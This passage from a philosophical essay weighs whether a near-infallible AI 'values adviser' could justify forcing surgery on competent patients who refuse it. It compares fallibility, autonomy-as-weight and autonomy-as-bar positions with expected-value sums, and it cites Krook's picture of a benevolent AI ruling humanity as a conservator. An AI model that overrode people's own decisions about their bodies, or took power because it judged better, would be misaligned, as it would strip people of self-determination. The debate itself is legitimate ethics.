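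In a 2013 review for The New York Review of Books, Sunstein sets out Sarah Conly's four tests for coercion. The activity must really defeat people's own long-term aims, the measure must work, its benefits must exceed its costs, and it must do better than the reasonable alternatives. The costs include the frustration of people who lose the choice. The translator's case could pass all four tests with a values adviser that had already tried to persuade her. It would probably fail the first with an outcome adviser, because nobody would know whether the operation served her aims or merely extended her life.

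Sunstein raises several objections. The first, as with Choice Engines, is that people want different things. Someone who keeps putting off a diet may care more about good meals than about his weight. Officials make mistakes too, and freedom of choice is a safety valve when they do. It also lets people learn, and bans create black markets. These are good objections to a ban on cigarettes. But a values adviser would know which dieters preferred the meals, and it answers every objection except those about learning and black markets.

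The anti-freeze case is also less like the translator's than Conly's argument requires. The man wants a sports drink, so stopping him from drinking anti-freeze serves his own aim. The translator, however, knows what she is turning down. Conly could reply that she does not fully appreciate what 25 years would be like. That may be true, but if a choice is uninformed whenever someone fails to imagine the future vividly, then hardly any refusal or consent is informed, and surgeons would have no more authority to operate on patients who agreed than on patients who refused.

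Conly also answers those who value autonomy for its own sake. She would be glad to let the government set safety standards for her car, because this frees her time for things she cares about more. That reasoning works for car safety, which few people want to study, but not for a patient when the decision about her own body is among the things she cares about most.

Conly's argument also loses a safeguard if the adviser exists. She denies that human irrationality could justify giving one group power over the rest, because everyone shares the same weaknesses. A values adviser does not share them, so if that is the only objection to rule by superior minds, there is no reason left to keep power from the adviser or the people who run it.

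*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) imagines a benevolent AI system that makes better decisions than people do and so, in effect, puts the whole human race under a conservatorship. This is the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot look after her own interests. People could either insist on deciding for themselves and do worse, or submit. Krook calls the loss of autonomy a harm that no reward can make up for, and compares it to slavery, whose American defenders claimed that enslaved people were happy.

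The comparison is far too strong for one forced operation, because the translator would still run her own life afterwards. It fits better if the adviser may also overrule her about her job and her marriage, and nothing limits the override sum to medicine.

### Autonomy as a weight or a bar

The simplest way to give autonomy a place in the sum is as another cost. If A is the moral cost of acting against a competent person's will, over and above anything that she loses by it, overriding pays when

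rG > (1 − r)H + K + A.

With G and H at 100, K at 20 and r at 99.9%, an A of 50 leaves a net gain of 29.8, so the override goes ahead. An A of 100 produces a net loss of 20.2, which protects the patient. But 25 good years are worth much more than 100 if a forced operation counts as a loss of only 20. If G is 1,000, the override produces a net gain of 878.9 even with A at 100.

A weight therefore protects people best when little is at stake. It would protect the translator's refusal of treatment for a sore knee, but not her refusal of treatment she needed to survive. Its defenders could make A larger than the value of a whole life. The weight would then protect every refusal that concerned only her, since an operation for her own good can never gain her more than that. But they would have to say that respecting her refusal was worth more than all the years of life she lost by refusing, which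 is hard to believe as a claim about value.

A bar instead excludes certain benefits from the weighing. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (Malm, 2005) explains that for Feinberg it does not matter how great a harm the state wants to prevent, or how little coercion it would take. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson, 2005) adds that, on Feinberg's view, a benefit that a person would not voluntarily seek is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. Applied to surgery, this removes G from the sum as a reason for force. The left side becomes zero, so it cannot exceed the right, whatever the value of r. The benefit is still a reason to advise the translator and try to persuade her, because neither overrides her.

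Removing G is better than making autonomy infinitely valuable, which Krook comes close to doing. If autonomy were infinitely valuable, that could be a reason to *force* the operation on the translator, because it would give her another 25 years of making decisions. Dworkin defended some paternalism in this way, as preserving a person's freedom. To protect the translator, the bar has to limit what others may do to her now, rather than set a target for how much autonomy she has over her lifetime.

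The bar also faces a hard case. Suppose that a single painless injection would give her the same 25 years, she refuses it because she is in a bad mood, and the values adviser knows that she will be delighted next week if someone gives it to her tonight. The bar forbids giving her the injection unless her mood is so bad that she has lost capacity. Feinberg suggests that anyone who wants to allow seat-belt laws should limit personal sovereignty to the critical decisions of a life. That limit would still protect her refusal, because a decision about whether she lives is clearly critical.

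People who would give her the injection are treating autonomy as a consideration that can be outweighed, though perhaps a very strong one. Cholbi takes this kind of position when he calls paternalism a powerful but not decisive objection. Since she has two years, doctors could also wait a week and ask her again. The bar on overriding a refusal looks harshest when there is no time to ask again.

### What each position costs patients

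Suppose 1,000 competent people refuse the values adviser's advice. For 100 of them, including the translator, their lives are at stake and G is 1,000. The other 900 face smaller losses, such as a stiff knee, and their G is 100. H is 100 and K is 20 for everyone, and the adviser is right in 99.9% of cases. The table shows the results if hospitals rely on the fallibility rationale alone, treat autonomy as a weight of 150, or treat it as a bar to compulsion. The gains are net of harm and the burden of compulsion, but the weight is not subtracted.

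| | People compelled | Expected number compelled wrongly | Expected gain to patients | Expected gain forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallibility alone | 1,000 | 1 | 169,710 | 0 |
| Autonomy as a weight | 100 | 0.1 | 97,890 | 71,820 |
| Autonomy as a bar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 169,710 |

If the adviser's fallibility is the only reason to protect refusal, patients get the best results by their own standards, but all 1,000 lose any say over their own bodies once they disagree with the adviser. Treating autonomy as one consideration to weigh against others lets the 900 with stiff knees and similar complaints refuse, but compels the 100 whose decisions matter most. Almost all of those 100 live longer and are better off as a result.

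Under the bar, the translator dies within two years, and nearly 100 others may too, even though an operation would have saved them and they would have valued the lives they went on to live. The bar protects one person in 1,000 from a mistaken operation. A supporter of the bar cannot say that the rest were better off left alone, because by stipulation they were not. He has to say that they had the right to make that mistake, and that the doctors had no right to prevent it by force.

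The number of avoidable losses depends on how many people go on refusing. If the adviser explained its advice well enough to change the minds of 600 of the 1,000, that number would fall by 60% without compelling anyone. The translator might be among the 600 if somebody found a way to shorten the five months, or told her truthfully that her recovery would be easier than her mother's.
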